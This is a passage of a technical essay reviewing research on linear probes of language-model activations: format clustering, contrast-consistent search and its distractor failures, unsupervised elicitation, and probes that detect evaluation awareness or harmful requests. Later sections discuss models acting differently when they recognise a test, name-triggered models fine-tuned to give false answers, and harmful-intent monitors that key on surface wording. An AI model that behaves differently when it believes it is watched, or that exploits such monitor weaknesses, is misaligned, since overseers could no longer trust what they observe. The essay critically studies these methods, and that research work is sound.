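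The classifier assigned both mixed types, the word problems and the facts inside equations, to language at every layer, although both need arithmetic. The facts inside equations even include an explicit subtraction and end in "=?", like the equations. Both types also formed their own clusters, separate from the simpler language and arithmetic prompts. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models have separate regions for different task formats rather than a single region for arithmetic.

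The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit a weaker one, that the last token's state carries a summary of vocabulary, length and style. Such a summary should produce a cluster for each dataset whether or not the model then performs the arithmetic in a shared way. Kisako and colleagues ran no interventions and say that a causal test would be stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues' result also counts against entirely separate mechanisms, since error detectors trained on bare sums still worked inside word problems. However, those detectors used the state at the equals sign of an intermediate step, while Kisako and colleagues used the state at the end of the question, before the model had written any steps. A model could group whole questions by format and still process the sums inside them in the same way.

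### Crossing questions with surface changes

In all these experiments, the form either stays fixed or changes along with the dataset. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, instead wrote 16 versions of each of 14 questions. The questions cover arithmetic, logic, facts and linguistics, and have answers such as "Yes" or "B". The versions combine two settings for each of four surface factors: the paraphrase, the wording of the answer constraint, an irrelevant preamble, and the output format instruction. Since every question appears in every combination, no surface factor predicts which question is asked.

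Guda recorded the final token's hidden state in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and divided it into four parts. The first is the direction that the model uses to score the token it predicts. After removing that direction, Guda used PCA across all prompts to find the few directions with the most remaining variance, called the leading block here. A further PCA, run after removing the leading block, found a second block. The remainder is everything else, more than 98% of the dimensions.

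In the leading block, prompts with the same question were clearly more alike than prompts with different questions. Guda measured this with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average similarities divided by their spread. It ranged from 1.55 to 1.91 in eight instruction-tuned models and from 0.47 to 1.35 in their base models. Paraphrasing had an effect of at most 0.063 on the leading block in the instruction-tuned models, compared with up to 0.26 in the base models. After instruction tuning, then, the strongest directions distinguished questions better and responded less to paraphrase, though the two effect sizes measure different things and are not directly comparable. LLaMA-7B, the model in the essay, is a base model, which may be one reason form was so prominent there.

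The leading block separated the questions more strongly than the second block did. The measurements therefore don't support the neat division in Guda's description of the prompt set, which assigns surface form to the leading block and question identity to the second.

Grouping by question is also not exactly the same as grouping by meaning, and it is even further from grouping by answer. Eleven of the 14 questions have a binary answer, so many different questions have the same answer. The two versions that Guda prints of one arithmetic item both contain the words "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?" and differ only in the instructions that follow. Prompts about the same question therefore share distinctive words, which could make them cluster together. All the printed examples also end in "Final answer:", so the surface factors do not change the final token and can affect its state only through attention.

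### What a stable spectrum can hide

In an accompanying post, Guda reports that adding clutter, paraphrasing, or changing the constraint or format barely changed the variance spectrum (how variance is spread over directions). Increasing the number of distinct items while keeping the number of prompts fixed widened it substantially. Guda gives no figures for these two comparisons, but does report that the effective number of dimensions, averaged across ten models, was about 4 for the 14 questions and 13.6 for a more varied set of 96 story openings.

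This could suggest that surface form matters little, but the measure cannot show that. Guda calculates the effective number of dimensions as the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. It equals 4 if four directions have equal variance and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. In the toy model, content alone has a variance of 1 in one direction, so the ratio is 1. Adding the template introduces a direction with a variance of 9, and the ratio rises only to (1 + 9)² / (1² + 9²) = 100/82, or about 1.2. The spectrum has barely widened, yet the template now accounts for 90% of the variance and determines the clusters.

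The number of factor levels also matters. If four surface factors with two settings each act additively, their effects fit into four directions, while 14 questions can differ in up to 13. New questions can therefore widen the spectrum more than new combinations of the same four factors, whatever their relative strength. Comparing the strengths would require each factor's share of the total variance, rather than the number of directions the variance covers.

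Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction lies about 84° to 87° from the main axes of variance, averaged over layers. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this doesn't necessarily mean that models actively keep them apart. But it is another reason not to expect a two-component plot to group prompts by predicted token.

### Why prompts with the same question can look less alike

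Guda's most surprising result is that, in the remainder, prompts from the same group were *less* alike than prompts from different groups. This reversal appeared in 27 of the 30 combinations of three prompt sets and ten instruction-tuned models. Guda suggests that prompts about the same question reach similar outputs through different states in the first two blocks, and that the remainder compensates for those differences. Guda notes in the preprint that other interpretations could also fit the data, and in the post that nothing in the experiments explains the reversal.

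A simpler candidate is that removing what a group has in common forces its members apart. Take the *n* versions of one question and subtract their mean from each. The resulting vectors *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

0 = |*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ|² = (sum of the *n* squared lengths) + (sum of the *n*(*n* − 1) dot products between different versions)

The average dot product between two different versions of the same question is therefore −1/(*n* − 1) times the average squared length. For *n* = 16, this is −1/15, or about −0.067. The average dot product between versions of two different questions is 0, because each question's vectors sum to zero. Prompts with the same question are therefore less alike on average than prompts with different questions in any data, including random numbers.

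The first two blocks may remove most of the group means, although Guda does not subtract them directly. The means of 14 groups differ in at most 13 directions, and the two blocks together have about 14 directions on this prompt set. PCA favours directions with high variance, and differences between questions are a large source of that variance. Because the PCA uses the same prompts that Guda then compares, it can also capture chance differences between the group means.

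The removal need not be complete. Let *B* be the average squared length of what is left of the group means, measured from the overall mean, and let *W* be the average squared length of the prompts' deviations from their own group's mean. With *G* groups, the average dot product within groups minus the average between groups is

*B* · *G*/(*G* − 1) − *W*/(*n* − 1)

This is negative if *B* is small enough. The table gives the limit for each of Guda's prompt sets.

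| Prompt set | Groups | Prompts per group | Average dot product within a group, relative to squared length, if the means are gone | Reversal if *B* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in crossed versions | 14 | 16 | −0.067 | 6% of *W* |
| Story openings | 12 | 8 | −0.143 | 13% of *W* |
| Mixed languages, code and mathematics | 21 | 4 | −0.333 | 32% of *W* |

If the groups were random, *B* would on average lie at these limits. A reversal therefore only requires the first two blocks to have removed a larger share of the differences between groups than of the differences within them.

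Guda's PCA finds its directions after subtracting the overall mean, but the projections use the original, uncentred vectors, so part of the mean stays in the remainder. This adds the same amount to the average dot product within groups and between groups, so their difference doesn't change. But Guda compares cosine similarities, which divide each dot product by the vectors' lengths. If the lengths are similar, the gap keeps its sign but shrinks. For example, if the remaining part of the mean makes up half the squared length, a gap of −0.067 becomes about −0.033.

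The crossed design can also produce the same result through wording. Two prompts with the same question always differ in at least one surface factor, whereas one in 16 pairs with different questions match in all four. If the question's contribution is gone and all that remains is an additive wording term whose length is equal across the 16 versions, pairs with the same question have an average cosine similarity of −1/15. Pairs with different questions average 0, because the one in 16 that match exactly offset the others. Leftover surface form could therefore make it look as if the model separates versions of the same question.

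Several of Guda's findings fit the group-mean explanation. The three exceptions to the reversal all occurred on the crossed questions, where the groups are largest and the expected effect is smallest. The reversal appeared in all 30 combinations when the highest-variance directions were also removed from the remainder, which would take out more of the group means. On the story openings, similarity within groups was already lower than similarity between groups in the second block. The leading block has 12 directions on that set, enough to hold the differences between 12 group means.

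These matches do not prove the explanation, since they depend on how much of the group means the blocks removed. The preprint's main text does not discuss the zero-sum constraint, and it lists the reversal among the results that its method does not build in. Running the same decomposition on artificial vectors, made from 14 group means and random noise with a similar variance spectrum, would test the explanation. If the artificial data show a reversal of the same size, the result needs no explanation specific to language models. If the reversal is larger in the real activations, any difference that remains after accounting for the shared wording term would be left for Guda's account to explain.

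## Why do unsupervised probes find an added word instead of the truth?

Researchers sometimes subtract averages to remove a wording difference they know about. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the unsupervised methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested, begins this way. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced CCS as a way to find out what a model knows when its output may be false and there are no labels to check it against. The subtraction removes the wording difference that the method creates, but it can leave behind one that comes with the data, such as an added "Banana" or "Shed".

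### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes *x*⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and *x*⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, one version ends by calling the sentiment positive and the other negative. Exactly one version in each pair is true, but CCS is not given labels showing which.

The researcher takes the last token's hidden state from each version, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻). These differ both in their final word and in whether the statement is true. To remove the effect of the final word, the researcher averages all the "Yes" states (μ⁺) and all the "No" states (μ⁻) and subtracts each average from its own half:

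φ̃(*x*⁺) = φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺  φ̃(*x*⁻) = φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻

Both halves now have a mean of zero, so they no longer form two clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, although the method doesn't depend on it.

A linear probe then converts each normalised state into a probability, *p*(*x*) = σ(θ·φ̃(*x*) + *b*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Training adjusts θ and *b* to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

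consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could get zero loss here by giving 0.5 every time. The confidence loss prevents that, because it is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero.

To answer a question, the researcher averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. The losses don't determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever reading is more accurate, so their figures can't fall below 50%.

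A simpler variant uses PCA instead of losses. It finds the top principal component of the differences φ̃(*x*⁺) − φ̃(*x*⁻) across all pairs and classifies each question by the sign of its projection onto that component. The two versions of a question are nearly identical apart from their truth, so truth should account for much of the variance in these differences.

Both methods did well at first. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the top-component method 70.1%. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and supervised logistic regression averaged 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the model UnifiedQA's accuracy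 fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's stayed high, at 83.8%.

### Many features satisfy the losses

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes–no property of the questions can have this kind of consistency, although Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to have it. Let *h* be 1 if the prompt contains "Banana" and 0 if it contains "Shed", and consider a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. For a "Banana" prompt, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0. For a "Shed" prompt, the probabilities swap and both losses are still zero. The probe is therefore optimal, even though its output only indicates which word was added.

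Their second theorem takes any probe and replaces *p* with 1 − *p* in both halves of the pair for any chosen set of questions. The loss stays the same, so for every way of sorting the questions into two groups there is a probe that scores equally well. The proof needs a symmetric version of the confidence loss because the original favours low probabilities. Under the original loss, a probe that gives the same value everywhere does best at 0.4. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a reanalysis of CCS, makes the basic point without the proof by observing that probabilities should add up to one for any binary variable.

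The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express all these solutions, or that training will find them. To predict the added word, a linear probe must score "positive" followed by "Banana" high and "negative" followed by "Banana" low, and do the reverse for "Shed". A direction that represents only the word cannot do this, because both prompts in a pair contain the same added word and so get the same score.

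### Added words, opinions and instructions

Yet when Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS 50 times on the altered film reviews, changing only the probe's starting weights, many runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy. On a dataset for classifying texts by topic, however, the top principal component of Chinchilla's activations still matched the correct answer, and both PCA and k-means found it. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, was also less affected by the added word.

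Farquhar and colleagues also tested distractions more realistic than a random word at the end of a prompt. In one experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probes may have detected only whether the final "positive" or "negative" repeated the word attributed to Alice, rather than tracking her opinion.

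In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Every question came with the same worked examples, in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs in Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, although their plots also showed a clear split between companies and other topics.

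The last experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and inserted no distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to read each question literally and avoid popular myths, and one version addressed this instruction to a "Professor Smith". Both versions improved accuracy in Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, but the differences were less systematic in the other models. The researchers treat the instruction as an irrelevant detail of the prompt, which is debatable because a warning about myths could change how a model evaluates an answer to a question about them.

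### Why the added word does not cancel

Subtracting one half of a pair from the other may not remove the effect of "banana", even though the word appears in both halves. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain that the model may represent the combination of the added word and the label, in addition to representing each separately.

Their argument is easiest to follow with three variables that each equal +1 or −1:

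- *s* is +1 for the version that ends in "positive" and −1 for the version that ends in "negative".
- *w* is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".
- *t* is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one.

A version is true if its label matches the review, so its truth is the product *st*. The hidden state is then

*h* = *m* + *s***L** + *w***W** + *t***R** + *st***T** + *sw***X**

where *m* is the average and the bold letters are vectors for the label, the word, the review's sentiment, the truth of the statement, and the combination of label and word. Subtracting the negative version from the positive one cancels every term without an *s* and doubles the rest:

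*h*⁺ − *h*⁻ = 2**L** + 2*t***T** + 2*w***X**

The word's own vector **W** has gone, as expected. Normalising the two halves separately also removes 2**L**, the constant difference between the labels. But it doesn't remove **X**, which averages to zero in each half because "Banana" and "Shed" are equally common there:

| Label | Added word | Coefficient of **X** | Difference within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
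| positive | Banana | +1 | +2 |
| negative | Banana | −1 | |
| positive | Shed | −1 | −2 |
| negative | Shed | +1 | |

The coefficient depends only on whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present (their exclusive-or, or XOR). It changes sign within each pair, just as truth does, so the difference within the pair depends on the added word. PCA then receives 2*t***T** + 2*w***X**. If the two vectors are at right angles and **X** is twice as long as **T**, the added word accounts for 80% of the variance and becomes the top component.

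CCS tends towards the same direction. If *a* and *b* are the projections of the two normalised halves onto a direction, both average zero, and the variance of their difference is

Var(*a* − *b*) = E[*a*²] + E[*b*²] − 2E[*ab*]

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last is large when the projections have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. This helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The two methods aren't equivalent, because CCS can also get confident outputs from a low-variance direction by giving it large weights. That may be why runs with different starting weights sometimes found different features.

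The derivation leaves out the rescaling step. If a researcher divides each half by its own standard deviation and the two standard deviations differ, some of **W** can also remain.

### Do models represent such combinations?

**X** is the interaction term of the additive model. With two labels and two words, any interaction has the XOR pattern, so the pattern can appear even if a language model doesn't compute an XOR for any purpose.

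An informal experiment with LLaMA-2-13B found XOR directions for features that a model has no obvious reason to combine. Statements about cities began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of them contained "not". A linear probe predicted the XOR of the two features almost perfectly. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each feature, but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%. A probe can reach 75% without an XOR direction by predicting "yes" whenever at least one feature is present, which is right for three of the four combinations. The XOR direction therefore seems to come from training.

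The replies in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion of this result, are more mixed. In a similar test with product reviews, one commenter found that probes reached over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on the XOR. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at a particular stage of training. A third suggested that the direction arises from interference. For example, two features might compete for the same attention heads, so that each is represented slightly differently when the other is present.

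Interference would probably produce a weak direction, and in LLaMA-2-13B the XOR was visible only from about the sixth principal component onwards. But subtracting the activations within each contrast pair cancels the strongest terms, including those for the added word and the review. Truth is then the main other source of variation, so the XOR can dominate the differences even when it is barely noticeable in the original activations.

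### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues remove the unwanted combination before training the probe. They first average the two halves of each pair, which cancels every term that contains *s*:

(*h*⁺ + *h*⁻)/2 = *m* + *w***W** + *t***R**

These averages still contain the added word but not the truth of the statement. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, then groups the averages. If it separates "Banana" from "Shed", *w* is constant in each cluster, and so is the unwanted term 2*w***X** in the pair differences. Normalising the positive and negative halves separately in each cluster removes this term and leaves 2*t***T**.

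Burns and colleagues had already done something similar by hand. They used about nine prompt templates per dataset and normalised each one separately, which removes the equivalent term for template and label. Clustering extends this to groupings the researcher doesn't know about.

Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar's experiments on layer 24 of Mistral-7B. They trained each method 50 times and tested it on reviews normalised in the ordinary way, so a probe could succeed only if its direction also worked without the clusters. The table shows each method's average accuracy at identifying the review's sentiment.

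| Method | Added words, ordinary normalisation | Added words, cluster normalisation | Alice's opinion, ordinary normalisation | Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Supervised regression | 0.94 | not applicable | 0.85 | not applicable |

Cluster normalisation recovered most of the accuracy lost to the added words, and it usually helped in the five other models tested. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but made almost no difference to the top-component method. In Phi-2, it made the probes worse. The opinion experiment also gave a different result from Farquhar's. Most ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance for the review's sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion, so a probe can fail to track the truth without tracking the added distraction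 instead.

The review appears in both halves of each pair, so the pair averages contain *t***R**, the sentiment of the review itself. If the algorithm splits the prompts by sentiment, *t* is constant in each cluster and normalisation removes the truth along with the nuisance. The same happens if the added word is confounded with sentiment, for example if every positive review ends in "Banana". Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the averages containing no information about the answer, which they say seems to hold in practice.

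The full derivation also includes a term for the combination of truth and the added word, which cluster normalisation does not remove. This term makes the truth direction differ between "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, so a single direction fits neither group exactly. This could be one reason the unsupervised methods stayed below the 0.94 that supervised regression reached.

### Whose knowledge does the probe find?

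Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice's dislike of companies was only implied. On Mistral-7B, the top-component method answered every company question correctly, and no CCS run consistently gave Alice's wrong answer. The model's own output did shift toward Alice's opinion, with accuracy on company questions falling from 0.96 to 0.39 when the examples showed her avoiding the word. In this case the unsupervised probes recovered correct answers that the output no longer gave, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B, which has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, represents Alice's implied opinion less prominently.

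Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of the "Professor Smith" instruction. Laurito and colleagues tested this on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous.

| Method, with ordinary normalisation | No instruction | Literal instruction | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Top component | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
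| Supervised regression | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation changed none of the unsupervised scores by more than 0.01. Laurito and colleagues conclude that there was no distracting feature to remove and that the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself, perhaps by making the model simulate a more careful speaker. Supervised regression scored the same under all three prompts, which suggests a more modest explanation, that true and false were about equally easy to tell apart with every prompt, but without the instruction this was not the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair. However, equal accuracy does not establish that the regression used the same direction each time.

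This leaves the harder problem of distinguishing the model's own knowledge from a simulated character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods too. A model predicts text better if it represents the beliefs of many kinds of people, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more consistency requirements would not single out that knowledge.

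One way to study the problem is to train models to give answers that are known to differ from the truth. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on maths questions only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations on Bob's prompts, even for harder problems than those in the probes' training data. Training a probe without labels would still require some criterion that favours the correct answer over Bob's.

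### Requiring agreement across paraphrases

A statement's truth also stays the same when someone rephrases it, which may not be the case for an added word. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used this property in an unsupervised method called VINC-S. Like the top-component method, it looks for a direction along which the activations vary strongly. It also favours directions that give opposite scores to a statement and its negation, and similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement. The idea comes from computer vision, where training a classifier to give the same answer for altered copies of an image can improve its performance.

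This protects only against features that vary between paraphrases. If one version of a review ends in "Banana" and another in "Shed", the unwanted term 2*w***X** changes sign between them, and the method penalises its direction. If all versions of a review keep the same word, the term is as stable as the truth, so the penalty does not affect it. The same applies to Alice's opinion if every paraphrase repeats it. Using more templates is not a reliable remedy either, since Farquhar and colleagues found that training on several templates instead of one made no major difference overall.

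*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows how limited a paraphrase test can be. It uses labels to find directions in Qwen2-7B that separate correct from incorrect answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions, then adds phrases such as "To be precise" and "Simply put" before each answer. Along these directions, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was about 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on altered answers to new questions, compared with 0.998 on its training data.

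The comparison between the two variances is weak evidence that the opening phrase has little influence on the probe, because the method chose the directions for their ability to separate the answers. The AUROC is better evidence. But the answer after the phrase never changes, so the test cannot detect whether the probe relies on the answer's vocabulary or length. The questions were also new, so the test does not show how much of the drop from 0.998 comes from the paraphrases.

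*RoParQ* (2025) applies the requirement to the model instead of the probe. It fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions to restate a multiple-choice question in its own words and check that it would choose the same option. This is meant to make answers more consistent, but a model can answer consistently even if its hidden states differ with the wording.

### Newer unsupervised methods

Some newer work searches for labels instead of a direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. It was more accurate than CCS on GSM8K (77% vs. 67%), TruthfulQA (91% vs. 63%) and Alpaca, a dataset of responses to instructions (68% vs. 53%). The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings, which favors CCS. Farquhar's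 objection still applies despite the higher accuracy, because a character's opinions can also be consistent and predictable from one another.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to stress such methods. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), includes both CCS and the top-component method among the existing probes. The researchers also tried combining several predictors, and combining unsupervised training with labels from easier tasks. These combinations sometimes did better than the other approaches, but no technique performed reliably well on all three challenges.

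## When does a trained probe read the format of its dataset?

Labels help a probe ignore a word added to prompts at random, such as "Banana" or "Shed", but they don't help it ignore features that differ between the classes. In many datasets, the positive and negative examples come from different sources, so the classes differ in almost every respect.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one of the 113 datasets for training probes tests whether a probe can tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the researchers took the hidden state from the last token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many separate features, on the language model Gemma-2-9B. One feature had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but it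 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. An ordinary logistic regression probe also gave its highest scores to punctuation when the researchers applied it to 2.8 million tokens of other text.

As in the toy model, testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal this problem if they come from the same sources as the training examples. When each source supplies only one class, as in Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning data, a probe that recognises only the source classifies every test prompt correctly. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, gives the same result.

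In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale, with 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two of them, leaving 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the others, the AUROC over all held-out prompts was 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed to infer labels from the dataset was easy to find.

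Format may not explain the whole drop from 0.996 to 0.912. A held-out dataset can contain a kind of attack that is missing from the others, and the combined AUROC compares scores from 17 different probes, which may not be on the same scale. The gap between the two procedures was also 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets are not the only cause. The malicious and benign prompts in a mixed dataset can still follow different conventions.

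### Evaluation awareness

Researchers study evaluation awareness because a model that recognises a test might behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A common approach is to train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from prompts people have sent to a chatbot. But benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, while chatbot users write more freely. The probe can therefore succeed by recognising the layout.

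In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context (evaluation or deployment) from format (benchmark or free-form) by using prompts with all four combinations. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and mathematics. The free-form deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT prompts as benchmark questions. The free-form evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues.

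A standard probe was trained only on the original benchmark questions and the ordinary ShareGPT prompts, and a "paired" probe was trained on all four groups. Both used the last token's hidden state at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of each group that each probe labelled as evaluation.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
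| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted all four groups by format. It labelled nearly all the rewritten ShareGPT prompts, but none of the MuTual lines, as evaluation. The results were almost identical at the other layers Devbunova reports, from layer 8 to layer 31.

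Length does not explain how the probe separated its training data, because Devbunova selected ShareGPT prompts to match the lengths of the benchmark questions. Before this matching, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT prompt had 113. A formal style does not explain the errors either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT prompts in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

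A flaw in the first rewrites suggests that small details of layout can matter a lot. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added an answer to the question, and the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. The added answers may have lowered the figure because they changed how the prompt ends, and the probe reads the last token.

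Paired training removes the correlation between format and label, much as using all four combinations removed the template from the difference of means in the toy model. The paired probe classified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation.

### What the paired probe may have learned

This result shows that some direction separates the two evaluation groups from the two deployment groups, but that direction may not represent evaluation. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so the source still predicts the label. Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the subjects of ShareGPT conversations, which are the same in both deployment groups, or the style of the individual benchmarks.

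A flat boundary can divide four points in any way if they don't all lie in one plane, and the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. If the four groups form compact clusters, a linear probe could therefore also learn an arbitrary grouping, such as original benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT prompts against the other two groups. Training a probe on that grouping would be a useful control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. If that probe were equally accurate, the paired probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that the model represents context.

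Devbunova used only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue, without the reasoning task that makes it a test item, and describes this as an approximation. A reader who saw only that line would have little reason to suspect a test, so the paired probe's perfect score on these lines is easier to explain by their style than by any recognition of being tested.

The paired probe did no better than the standard one on prompts from new sources, which are a harder test. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and both labelled every prompt as deployment. A probe that had learned to detect benchmark prompts should have flagged some of them, even though they read much like requests from real users.

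Devbunova claims only that the usual training data cannot isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The experiments used only linear probes on one model.

Another way to avoid separate sources is to present the same task in two ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One version of each task reads like a user asking for help, and the other might refer explicitly to a benchmark or test. The probe can no longer use multiple-choice layout to tell the two versions apart, but it can still use a word like "benchmark". It may then detect that the prompt mentions a test rather than the model's own inference that it is being tested.

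### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful intent are often trained on data with a similar mismatch, with malicious prompts from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last token's hidden state in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same pair of datasets, but often fell sharply on prompts from other datasets. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the accuracy of a probe trained on the malicious dataset ForbiddenQuestions and the benign dataset Alpaca fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on AdvBench. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the probe classified nearly all of them as benign.

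Such a collapse in accuracy can overstate how much worse the probe has become at separating malicious prompts from harmless ones, because accuracy also depends on the score above which a prompt counts as malicious. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% in another. The same probes still ranked harmful prompts in the second dataset above harmless ones better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84.

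Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the counts of words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from the training sources, and usually above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, but this does not show that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons.

To test the probes more directly, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the prompts' grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless prompts to remove the original instruction patterns. The table shows how often the probes misclassified each version as malicious when the benign training examples came from Alpaca.

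| Model | Original dataset | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

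After the harmful content was replaced, the probes correctly classified only about a fifth to a third of the prompts as harmless. Paraphrasing the prompts corrected most of the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the instruction patterns of the malicious datasets. They also found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes therefore seem to respond to trigger words as well as instruction patterns.

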